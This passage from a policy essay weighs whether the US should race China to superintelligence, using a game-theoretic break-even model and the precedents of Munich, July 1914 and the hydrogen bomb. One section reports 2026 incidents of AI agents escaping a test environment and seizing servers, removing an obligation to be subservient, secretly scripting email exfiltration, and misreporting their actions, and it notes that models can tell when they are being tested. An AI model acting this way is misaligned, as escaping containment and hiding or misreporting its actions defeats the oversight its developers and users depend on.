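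Clark warns people who advise governments that leaders who come to believe in powerful AI may also become readier to attack. But an agreement probably requires the same belief, since a government won't give up much to prevent something it considers fantasy. The effect depends on which part of the argument the government hears. Beijing can learn from American talk of a race that superintelligence would be decisive, which is a reason to attack or to race, but not that the winner might lose control of it, which is a reason to agree.

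### Whether China is racing

If China would have raced whatever the United States did, these costs don't count against racing, because no agreement would have prevented them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That finding is about who tells the story, and the story could be true even though some of the people who tell it profit from it.

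His article with Loke has more direct evidence. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The country's top leaders mainly want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

In April 2025 ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer pointed out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, had called for developing "artificial general intelligence" in 2023. The sceptic answered that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and that the party newspaper later explained it as AI that can do many different tasks. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it planned data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

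The believer replied that China would build clusters as large if American controls let it buy the chips. But by one estimate China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and spread them across many small clusters, some underused. A government in a hurry would probably have brought them together. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It said that a drastic centralisation of resources or a different tone in public statements could indicate a change.

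The tone has since changed a little. China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths towards AGI and lists general-purpose models separately, so the Chinese term for AGI can no longer be read, as sceptics read it, to mean only general-purpose AI. Qian makes this point in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* but still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will arrive soon and transform everything. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian sees no secret Manhattan Project.

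Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI its "ultimate goal". According to ChinaTalk, the company committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than all its capital spending in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Wu's reasoning was commercial. He said that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

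Business talk about AGI shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes jokes about the hype at an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai. Even if Alibaba wants superintelligence for profit, that doesn't make the Chinese state a defector. But Graylin, who is otherwise critical of American fears, accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the state can still direct such companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

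Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think China is pursuing AGI by another route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring "embodied" approaches, in which AI learns by acting in an environment. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a key strategic goal of research in both the United States and China.

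Qian adds that Chinese labs may be working on self-improving AI without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, and Qian thinks Western analysts are looking for words that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use. If so, official documents are weak evidence either way, and where the chips go is better evidence. As of early 2025, it favoured the sceptic.

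### Geneva and Peru

A country that isn't racing may still be unwilling to limit anything. Biden and Xi authorised talks on the dangers of AI when they met near San Francisco in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Geneva the next year with high hopes. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026, based on the accounts of four attendees, that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

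Both kinds of rival would object to export controls, so either could have behaved like this. In 2024 Beijing may not have been either kind on superintelligence, because it had little reason to form a firm view about trading away a technology it didn't expect soon.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. He thinks China is behind because its labs lack computing power, and some of their leaders have said they may never catch up. If he is right, China's apparent restraint is partly a result of American controls, and nobody knows what China would do without them. The million chips that China left scattered in 2024 are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out. The Los Angeles Times also warns that China could use its position as the follower to win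 concessions, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

A few months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and pledged to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". Even a defector could have signed the pledge, since it did nothing to slow AI development and neither government was likely to want a machine making launch decisions. But Beijing accepted a limit on one use of AI while American export controls remained in force, which few people would have predicted after Geneva.

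### What American measures have changed

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how American talk of a race could lead China to race. If Chinese leaders accept the American claim that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they will have to catch up or stop everyone else. Beijing's protests are weak evidence that this is happening, but its policies have also changed.

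The clearest changes are in chip policy. China responded to American restrictions by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. The fund is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the third in a series that began in 2014, years before the main American controls.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence of its intentions. After Washington allowed sales of the chip, Beijing made Chinese companies get approval before buying it, and the US commerce secretary's remarks in spring 2026 suggested that Nvidia had sold none in China, according to Graylin. Beijing also pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them, so the move away from American chips was partly government policy. Beijing probably wasn't racing to superintelligence at the time, since a government in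 a hurry would have bought as many H200s as it could. But a government that expected the race to last a decade might have made the same choice.

There is much less evidence that American measures changed China's policy on AGI itself. Qian attributes the new line in the five-year plan largely to Chinese scientists, among them Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. But the shortage of chips has probably influenced what these scientists propose. Many of them expect AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world, an approach that depends less on computing power and makes use of China's factories. Qian thinks this approach is also much slower than the one American labs are taking. If the controls encouraged this approach, supporters of an entente could count that as a success.

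Washington would find it hard to undo the change in chip policy. Even if it lifted every control tomorrow, Beijing would have good reason to keep its new factories, because a later president could bring the controls back.

### How Washington looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could have the same debate about the United States, and anyone arguing that it is racing would have plenty of evidence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The leading American labs also say openly that they are trying to build AGI.

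The sceptic would answer that Washington has no AGI project of its own, has loosened its chip controls, and has had a White House adviser who called imminent AGI a distraction. The sceptic could win on government policy, as in ChinaTalk's debate, but the believer would win on chips, because American companies do gather them in enormous clusters. Beijing may see little difference between the US government racing and letting its companies race.

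If the Biden administration went to Geneva hoping for real limits, China also lost an opportunity by treating the proposal as a trap. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but its view was "far more laissez-faire". China had some reason to be suspicious, though. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the Biden administration had reportedly built its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI, so the government proposing limits was also trying to hold China back.

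Beijing might instead underestimate the United States. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely and judge it competently, but notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Beijing might not realise how far behind it was until little time remained. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst quoted by Qian, fears that a country that comes to believe in AGI late will pay more to catch up, and that the result could be dangerous.

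### Racing first and agreeing later

Advocates of racing can reply that needless racing does no harm beyond delay, because a government that races this year can still sign an agreement next year.

Events in 2026 lend this some support. The race produced Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. The two governments agreed on the channel in September. Sarah Kreps goes further in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that faster development could make relations more stable because the ambiguous period before AGI is itself dangerous. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the danger is the unrestrained competition.

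However, the value of a later deal depends on how likely it is to remain possible. Suppose that needless racing causes a loss of 10 units if no agreement ever follows, but only 2 if the two countries race for a few years and then sign one. If misplaced trust causes a loss of 20 units, the break-even trust changes as follows.

| Chance that a deal is still possible later | Expected cost of needless racing | Break-even trust |
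|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 91% |
| 70% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 30% | 7.6 | 72% |
| 0% | 10 | 67% |

The reply is strong if a deal is almost certain to remain possible, but a race makes that less likely. AI systems might begin improving themselves before the two governments finish negotiating, or hidden projects might become too small for inspectors to find. After several years of racing, China's leaders might also no longer believe any American promise.

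Racers hope to gain bargaining power, but that power could also fade, as an entente's could, if China comes to need American technology less. The American lead may be smaller than it looks. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, less than half of ChinaTalk's later estimate.

Winning first and negotiating afterwards would give Beijing another reason to distrust an American offer. The United States would be making it while it had a monopoly on AGI to protect, which is when Burdette and Demelash think an attack is relatively most likely. An agreement before either side has AGI avoids this problem, much as some American scientists wanted to seek a ban on the hydrogen bomb before anyone had tested one.

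Restraint also keeps an option open, because a country that has slowed down under an agreement can go back to racing if its rival cheats, though it loses the months it takes to notice and restart. That option disappears if the cheater pulls decisively ahead first, just as the option of a later deal disappears if someone loses control of its AI. If neither happens, switching from restraint to racing is easier than switching from racing to an agreement, because a government can resume racing alone, while an agreement requires the consent of a rival that has spent years preparing to win.

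## How the difficulty of alignment decides which mistake is worse

Two advisers can agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race. Suppose both think China is 60% likely to be a willing rival. One expects engineers to fix alignment problems as they come up, so she worries mainly about China winning. The other expects a hurried project to produce a system that nobody can control, whichever country builds it, so he thinks needless racing is the worse mistake. Better intelligence about China wouldn't settle their argument, because they disagree about alignment.

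### Four cases

In this section, alignment is easy if a developer in a hurry could still keep a superintelligence under control, and hard if the developer would probably fail without years of extra research. There are then four cases.

| | China is willing | China is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Racing wastes money and may cause a crisis, but the winner probably keeps control | Holding back lets China win, and China probably keeps control of what it builds |
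| **Alignment is hard** | Racing risks a disaster that both countries would have agreed to avoid | A disaster is likely whatever the United States does |

If alignment is easy and China is willing to cooperate, the two countries can probably recover from the mistake of racing. The winner controls its system and can still share the benefits. But the race could lead to a war or a dictatorship in the winning country, and an obedient superintelligence would make the dictatorship easier to run.

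Misplaced trust does the most harm if alignment is easy and China defects. China then builds a superintelligence that does what the Communist Party wants, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner fears.

Needless racing does the most harm if alignment is hard and China is willing to slow down. Both governments would have accepted a slowdown, but instead they run a large risk of losing control of AI. Tegmark had this danger in mind when he wrote of a "suicide race".

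If alignment is hard and China is a defector, neither choice works well. China would probably lose control of whatever it built, so the United States would lose little by falling behind, but an uncontrolled Chinese system would still endanger Americans. Washington would do more good by helping to make the Chinese project safer, or by persuading Chinese leaders that they can't control what they are building. Persuading them might also stop China being a defector, because a government that expects to lose control has less reason to race.

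### Break-even trust

If *M* is the loss from misplaced trust and *N* the loss from needless racing, the earlier break-even calculations follow one formula:

break-even trust = *M* ÷ (*M* + *N*).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

The model by Roussel and colleagues supplies both losses. At the settings used before, with two level countries, a winner's advantage of 1 and a 15% chance that a winner that raced loses control,

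*M* = 0.243 − 0.027 × *C*

*N* = 0.123 × *C* − 0.195

where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is compared with the value of a safe win.

Pausing against a racer lowers a country's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%, and this drop is the 0.243 in *M*. Pausing also makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. If both countries race, the winner has certainly cut corners and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the racer wins only 82% of the time and the risk is 12.3%. This 2.7-point difference is the 0.027 in the formula.

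Racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5%, and this increase is the 0.195 in *N*. But racing also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Each unit of *C* therefore increases the loss from needless racing by about four and a half times as much as it reduces the loss from misplaced trust.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Loss from misplaced trust | Loss from needless racing | Break-even trust | Break-even trust if China races in reply |
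|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 79% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 48% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 13% | 7% |

An adviser who is 60% sure that China is willing should race if she puts *C* at 2 and hold back if she puts it at 3 or 6.

The last column assumes that if the United States races, a China that was willing to pause will notice and race too. This is probably more realistic than the assumption behind the ordinary break-even figures, that China would keep pausing. Needless racing then gives up the whole difference between a mutual pause and a mutual race, which is 0.53 when *C* is 3. Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control (a *C* of zero) should hold back if they are more than about 76% sure that China would do the same.

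### How much danger haste adds

In the model, the difficulty of alignment affects the 15% risk, not *C*. Roussel and colleagues assume that countries gain speed by accepting risk, so doubling the risk to 30% also doubles the boost to a country's lead. That describes a country that cuts more corners, whereas a harder alignment problem would raise the risk without adding speed. The table therefore also shows the result with the speed gain fixed. *C* is 3 throughout.

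| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Break-even trust, speed gain fixed | Break-even trust, speed rising with risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: race whatever the rival does | 95% |
| 10% | 96% | 62% |
| 15% | 48% | 48% |
| 20% | 24% | 39% |
| 30% | Below 1% | 27% |

If the speed gain is held fixed, someone who puts the risk at 10% should race unless she is almost certain that China is willing to cooperate, while someone who puts it at 20% should hold back even if he thinks China will probably defect. Probably no discovery about China's intentions would matter as much as this difference of 10 percentage points.

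These figures assume that a winner that paused is perfectly safe. If alignment were so hard that any winner had a 50% chance of losing control, even after a pause, racing would again be the best choice against either kind of rival. Somebody always builds superintelligence in this model, so a country might as well be first. If the risk were 50% for a winner that paused and 65% for one that raced, the break-even trust would be below 1%. The case for a temporary pause therefore depends on how much safer the extra time would make the system. Someone who thinks extra time wouldn't help at all should want a lasting ban, which the model doesn't include.

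### A careful racer

Some advocates of racing argue that the difficulty of alignment is a reason to race. If a careless rival would probably cause a disaster, they say, a careful country should build advanced AI first. This is a version of the claim that a lead allows more safety. To represent it in the model, suppose that the United States races with a 5% risk and only a third of the usual speed gain, while China, if it races, accepts the full 15% risk. *C* is again 3.

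| American choice | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race carefully | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Race at full speed | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Careful racing does almost exactly as well as pausing if China pauses, and better if China races. Pausing would be the better choice only if the United States were about 97% sure that China would pause too. Roussel and colleagues leave a middle option like this to later work, but they expect a "Goldilocks-zone" in which it would be the rational choice. This is probably the best argument for Amodei's proposal to keep developing AI at a controlled pace.

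Careful racing has two weaknesses. If a willing China reacted to it by racing at full speed, the United States would get −0.11 instead of 0.50, and the break-even trust would fall to about 10%. Once China is racing, the United States also does better by abandoning caution, so Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States would stay careful under pressure.

### Testing in a closed laboratory

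Another reply is that a government could build superintelligence without releasing it, test it in a sealed facility, and use it only if it passed. The government would also learn how dangerous such systems are, which would help it decide what treaties to seek. If testing caught half of the systems that would have escaped control, and didn't slow the project, the risk would fall from 15% to 7.5%. With a *C* of 3, racing would then be the best choice whatever China did.

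The argument assumes that the facility can contain the system and that the tests are informative, and both assumptions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. They also explain that good behaviour in training is weak evidence, because a system with goals quite different from what its developers want could earn the same rewards and act on those goals later. And, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, a test helps only if the developer is in a position to stop.

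### If the rival's mistake harms everyone

A third objection is to pausing unilaterally. In the original model, a country that pauses while its rival races loses more than half of its chance of a safe win but lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than three percentage points. It may also lose a means of defence, since a country with a powerful, well-controlled AI might be able to contain a rival's uncontrolled one. In that case, a failed attempt at restraint could be worse than no attempt.

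However, the same fact can support pausing, because if the loser of the race also finishes its own system, that adds a second chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model leaves this out. Two independent 15% risks combine to about 28%, compared with 15% if the United States pauses and only China finishes. With a *C* of 3, pausing would then be better than racing even against a defector.

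So much depends on whether the winner could stop the loser, or protect itself from what the loser built. Rendall and colleagues are wary of relying on such protection. They warn that a successfully aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The best-documented failure of containment is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they communicated through unauthorised channels, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. This is direct evidence against the plan to test dangerous systems in a closed laboratory, because the escape happened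 during a test.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and he called such events "significant loss of control" (Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*). A United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control also covers systems that humans cannot reliably direct or constrain, and the July agents arguably met that standard for a few days. But OpenAI stopped them, so this was not the permanent loss that *C* represents. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to solve the test.

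*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases from the first disclosures under a new OpenAI framework, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits (Centrum.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). OpenAI disputes the state's account and says it has added safeguards and that the whole industry faces the same risks.

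Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but wasn't sure, that the cause was its training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. If so, a safety measure produced the unsafe behaviour. A developer in a race would have little time to look for such side effects.

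OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports both optimism and pessimism about alignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking permission, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Pessimists can point out that control got worse as capability improved, and optimists that the tests revealed the problem and the company gave up a planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" (quoted in Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model that checks back too often leaves work unfinished, and one that pushes through obstacles may exceed its authority.

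There is also evidence against alarm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites broad agreement among experts that AI at the time wasn't capable enough to cause a lasting loss of control. That was before the break-in at Hugging Face, but no evidence has emerged since of a system that its developers couldn't eventually stop. People can also blame AI too readily. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators traced the failures to a software bug, a router installation and a shortage of network capacity.

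These incidents mainly involve systems much weaker than superintelligence, so they can't establish how hard it would be to align a superintelligent system. But they show that leading companies, competing with each other, have failed to contain the systems they already have. That should raise one's estimate of the risk that haste adds, though how much to raise it is a matter of judgment.

### If superintelligence isn't coming soon

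The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts the whole scenario in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that AI has made striking advances in mathematics, but argues that no system has come close to improving its own general intelligence without human help. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go within a learning framework that people had designed. Other systems have rewritten parts of their own software, but towards goals that people supplied. Klainerman sees no sign that such a process could invent new concepts, as physicists did when they moved from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

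If he is right, a loss of control is unlikely for now. Without superintelligence, neither country could win a permanent victory, so misplaced trust would also do much less harm. Doubts about superintelligence therefore weaken the optimist's fear of China as much as the pessimist's fear of losing control of AI. Someone could still favour racing if they thought that a controllable AI, short of superintelligence, would decide wars.

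Klainerman's argument is about whether machines can replace human originality. Amodei's worry does not depend on their doing so, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

### How far the experts disagree

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Rendall and colleagues note that 40% of researchers in the same survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

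Well-known individuals differ much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects these estimates:

| Person | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment or a wider catastrophe. Amodei's estimate, as Scher and colleagues quote it, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People also make different assumptions about how governments and companies will respond. The list leaves out researchers who put the risk near zero.

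Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. The surveyors attributed the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. Across 241 models, the median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. They learned from much the same text, so their agreement is probably weak evidence about the risk itself.

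People's estimates vary enough to justify opposite policies. In the model, with a *C* of 3 and the speed gain fixed, the researchers' median of 5% means the United States should race whatever China does. With the mean of 16.2% from the same survey, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than about 41% likely to be willing. With estimates above 30%, it should hold back almost regardless of China.

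The survey answers also don't quite match the inputs the model requires. Researchers gave an overall risk, which already includes their guesses about whether superintelligence will arrive and whether countries will race to build it. A government choosing between racing and restraint needs separate estimates of the risk if the leading countries race and the risk if they slow down. Someone who gives an overall risk of 10% might think racing doubles the danger or makes no difference, and those beliefs lead to different policies.

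## Munich, July 1914 and other precedents

Even a government that knew exactly how dangerous haste was would have to guess how its rival would behave, and people usually appeal to history when they make such guesses. Many take Munich in 1938 as proof that concessions encourage an aggressor, and July 1914 as proof that mutual fear and haste can cause a war that few wanted. Historians dispute both lessons. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet breach of the ban on biological weapons are less famous but more closely resemble a race over a technology.

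### Where the AI debate gets its history

Advocates of racing rarely mention Munich by name. Aschenbrenner comes close by opening the China chapter of Situational Awareness with quotations from Winston Churchill, the best-known opponent of the Munich agreement. But he cites Churchill for his predictions about terrible weapons rather than his criticism of appeasement. The quotations come from a 1924 essay in which Churchill called war "the story of the human race" and imagined a bomb "no bigger than an orange" that could destroy a town.

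Henry Kissinger told The Economist in 2023 that the United States and China were in a "classic pre-World War One situation", in which neither had much room for concessions and any upset could be catastrophic. He thought AI left them only five to ten years to find a way to get along.

Most other writers on AI draw their precedents from the nuclear age. In The Free Press, the historian Niall Ferguson recalls that Kissinger made his name in the 1950s with a book on nuclear strategy, and wants someone to write the equivalent for AI. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and doubts that it could keep one on superintelligence unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

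*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines the United States building a device during the Cold War that could shoot down every Soviet missile. It argues that Moscow would have had to take drastic action before the device was finished, and that Beijing would do the same in an AI race. The nearest real case is President Reagan's missile defence programme of 1983, which alarmed Soviet leaders but didn't provoke an attack. The programme is a weak test of the idea because few experts expected it to work soon.

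### Munich

In September 1938 Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government had no seat at the talks. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home promising "peace for our time". Hitler occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland in September 1939.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and made concessions to postpone a war, not to prevent it for good. The balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and the British expected rearmament to reverse it by the end of the decade. Ripsman and Levy therefore reject the usual view of Munich as the plainest case of misplaced trust in modern history, in which Chamberlain thought that Hitler had limited grievances, satisfied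 them, and found that Hitler wanted more.

If they are right, Britain was hedging, and its leaders never trusted Hitler as the standard account assumes. Other scholars disagree. The journal published replies by Barros, Imlay and Resnick as *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009). The historian Tim Bouverie calls the buying-time argument a justification invented afterwards. According to *On Appeasement*, a blog review of his book, he points out that Germany out-armed Britain in 1938 and 1939, and that Chamberlain saw appeasement as a permanent solution and was reluctant to speed up rearmament even after Munich. The reviewer largely shares Bouverie's view of Chamberlain's party but complains that he gives the buying-time question only a few paragraphs.

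*When states appease* explains appeasement by domestic politics rather than strategy. Leaders tend to appease when the need for security conflicts with their domestic goals, and Chamberlain had strong electoral reasons to spend money on things other than defence. The three accounts can overlap, because a prime minister could hope for peace, want time in case he was wrong, and prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

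A hedge of this kind works only if the hedger gains more from the delay than the rival does. Britain used the year after Munich to extend its radar chain and equip its squadrons with Spitfires, of which it had almost none in September 1938. In the same year, Germany seized Czechoslovakia's arms factories and tanks, and it sent some of the tanks into France in 1940. Historians still argue about who gained more. It is also unclear how much firmness could have achieved. According to HistoryNet, neither Britain nor France had the forces to strike a decisive blow against Germany at any time between 1936 and 1939.

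The danger was fairly visible. Hitler had already sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria, and Churchill and others warned against the Munich agreement when Chamberlain signed it. But many British people saw Hitler's moves as a defeated country recovering its own territory, and that view became indefensible only when German troops entered Prague.

Munich fits some AI policies much better than others. Ripsman and Levy define appeasement as a series of sustained, asymmetrical concessions. Selling advanced chips to China in the hope of better relations might qualify, but a pause that binds both countries and lets each inspect the other doesn't, because both give something up. Comparing such a pause to Munich amounts to predicting that the other side will cheat, and the biological weapons case is better evidence about that.

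### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it did to Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany's war plan required it to attack France through Belgium almost as soon as it mobilised, so it couldn't mobilise in response to Russia without starting a war in the west. Britain joined on 4 August, 12 days after the ultimatum. About nine million soldiers died in the war.

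Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known recent account of the First World War as one that nobody quite intended. It describes Europe's leaders as "watchful but unseeing" and spreads responsibility among Vienna, Berlin, St Petersburg, Paris and Belgrade. Each government thought it was responding to the others, and few of their leaders imagined what the war would be like.

Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders were chiefly responsible for the war because they knowingly risked a general war to make Germany a world power. He later argued that they had been preparing for one since December 1912, when the Kaiser met his military chiefs and the head of the army said that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". Fischer also relied on a list of German war aims from September 1914 that included annexations and economic control of central Europe. His critics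 answered that the list dates from after the fighting began and that the 1912 meeting led to few immediate preparations. Successors such as John Röhl still argued that Berlin had wanted the war.

These interpretations imply opposite mistakes. If Clark is right, governments that would have accepted a settlement rushed to mobilise against one another, the worst form of needless racing. If Fischer is right, Russia and France were arming against a defector, and the clearest error was Britain's misplaced trust in Germany. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, spent much of July expecting Berlin to help him restrain Austria-Hungary, as it had during the Balkan wars, and didn't give Germany a blunt warning until 29 July.

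The evidence probably supports something between them. Germany and Austria-Hungary took the decisions that made a wider war likely, and both hid their intentions while Vienna prepared the ultimatum. But German generals also feared Russia's large military expansion, which they expected to be complete by about 1917, and they doubted that Germany could win a war after that. Katzke and Futerman attribute the same motive for preventive attack to a state losing an AI race. July 1914 isn't a pure case of the spiral model, but even on Fischer's account it gives little support for racing, because a state with aggressive aims chose its moment partly out of fear of falling behind.

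Grey and his counterparts could see very little of this. Governments were also divided. At the end of July the German chancellor was urging Vienna to limit its attack while the head of the German army was urging it to mobilise. A Russian official with perfect intelligence from both offices might still not have known what Germany wanted. Limits on Russia's military expansion might have reduced the generals' fear, but would have done nothing about the ambitions that Fischer describes.

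### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most atomic scientists had predicted four or five years, but officials and members of Congress had forgotten this or never known it. Edward Teller and other physicists called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes what happened when the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start such a programme.

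The eight advisers who met that October all opposed an all-out effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

Neither group relied on Soviet goodwill. Both argued that if Moscow went ahead anyway, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a cheater's test, which mattered because, according to the committee, nobody could be confident that a design worked without exploding one. Although they opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, the advisers recommended making more atomic bombs, producing more uranium and plutonium, and continuing research on using small fusion reactions to boost ordinary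 bombs.

Advocates of the bomb replied that the Russians would build it sooner or later, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power or even amount to surrender. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. An article in The New York Review of Books calls Fermi and Rabi's plan the "neglected alternative" because neither the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb nor the hawks who wanted it took up the plan.

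*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article about Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, notes that Sakharov, who supplied the main ideas for the first Soviet hydrogen bombs and later became a dissident, thought the plan would have failed. He wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity and tried to exploit it either way. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed guess. But the dates support him. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes how his teacher, Igor Tamm, and several students joined the work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, long before Truman's decision. Another article in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that the Soviet side hesitated.

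A 1994 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists takes the opposite view, that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb because it heard about Teller's. The historian David Holloway partly supports this in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, with evidence that intelligence about early American research first interested the Soviets in the weapon, and that Truman's decision and the American tests made their work more urgent. American efforts probably started and hurried the Soviet programme, but by 1950 a pledge was unlikely to stop it.

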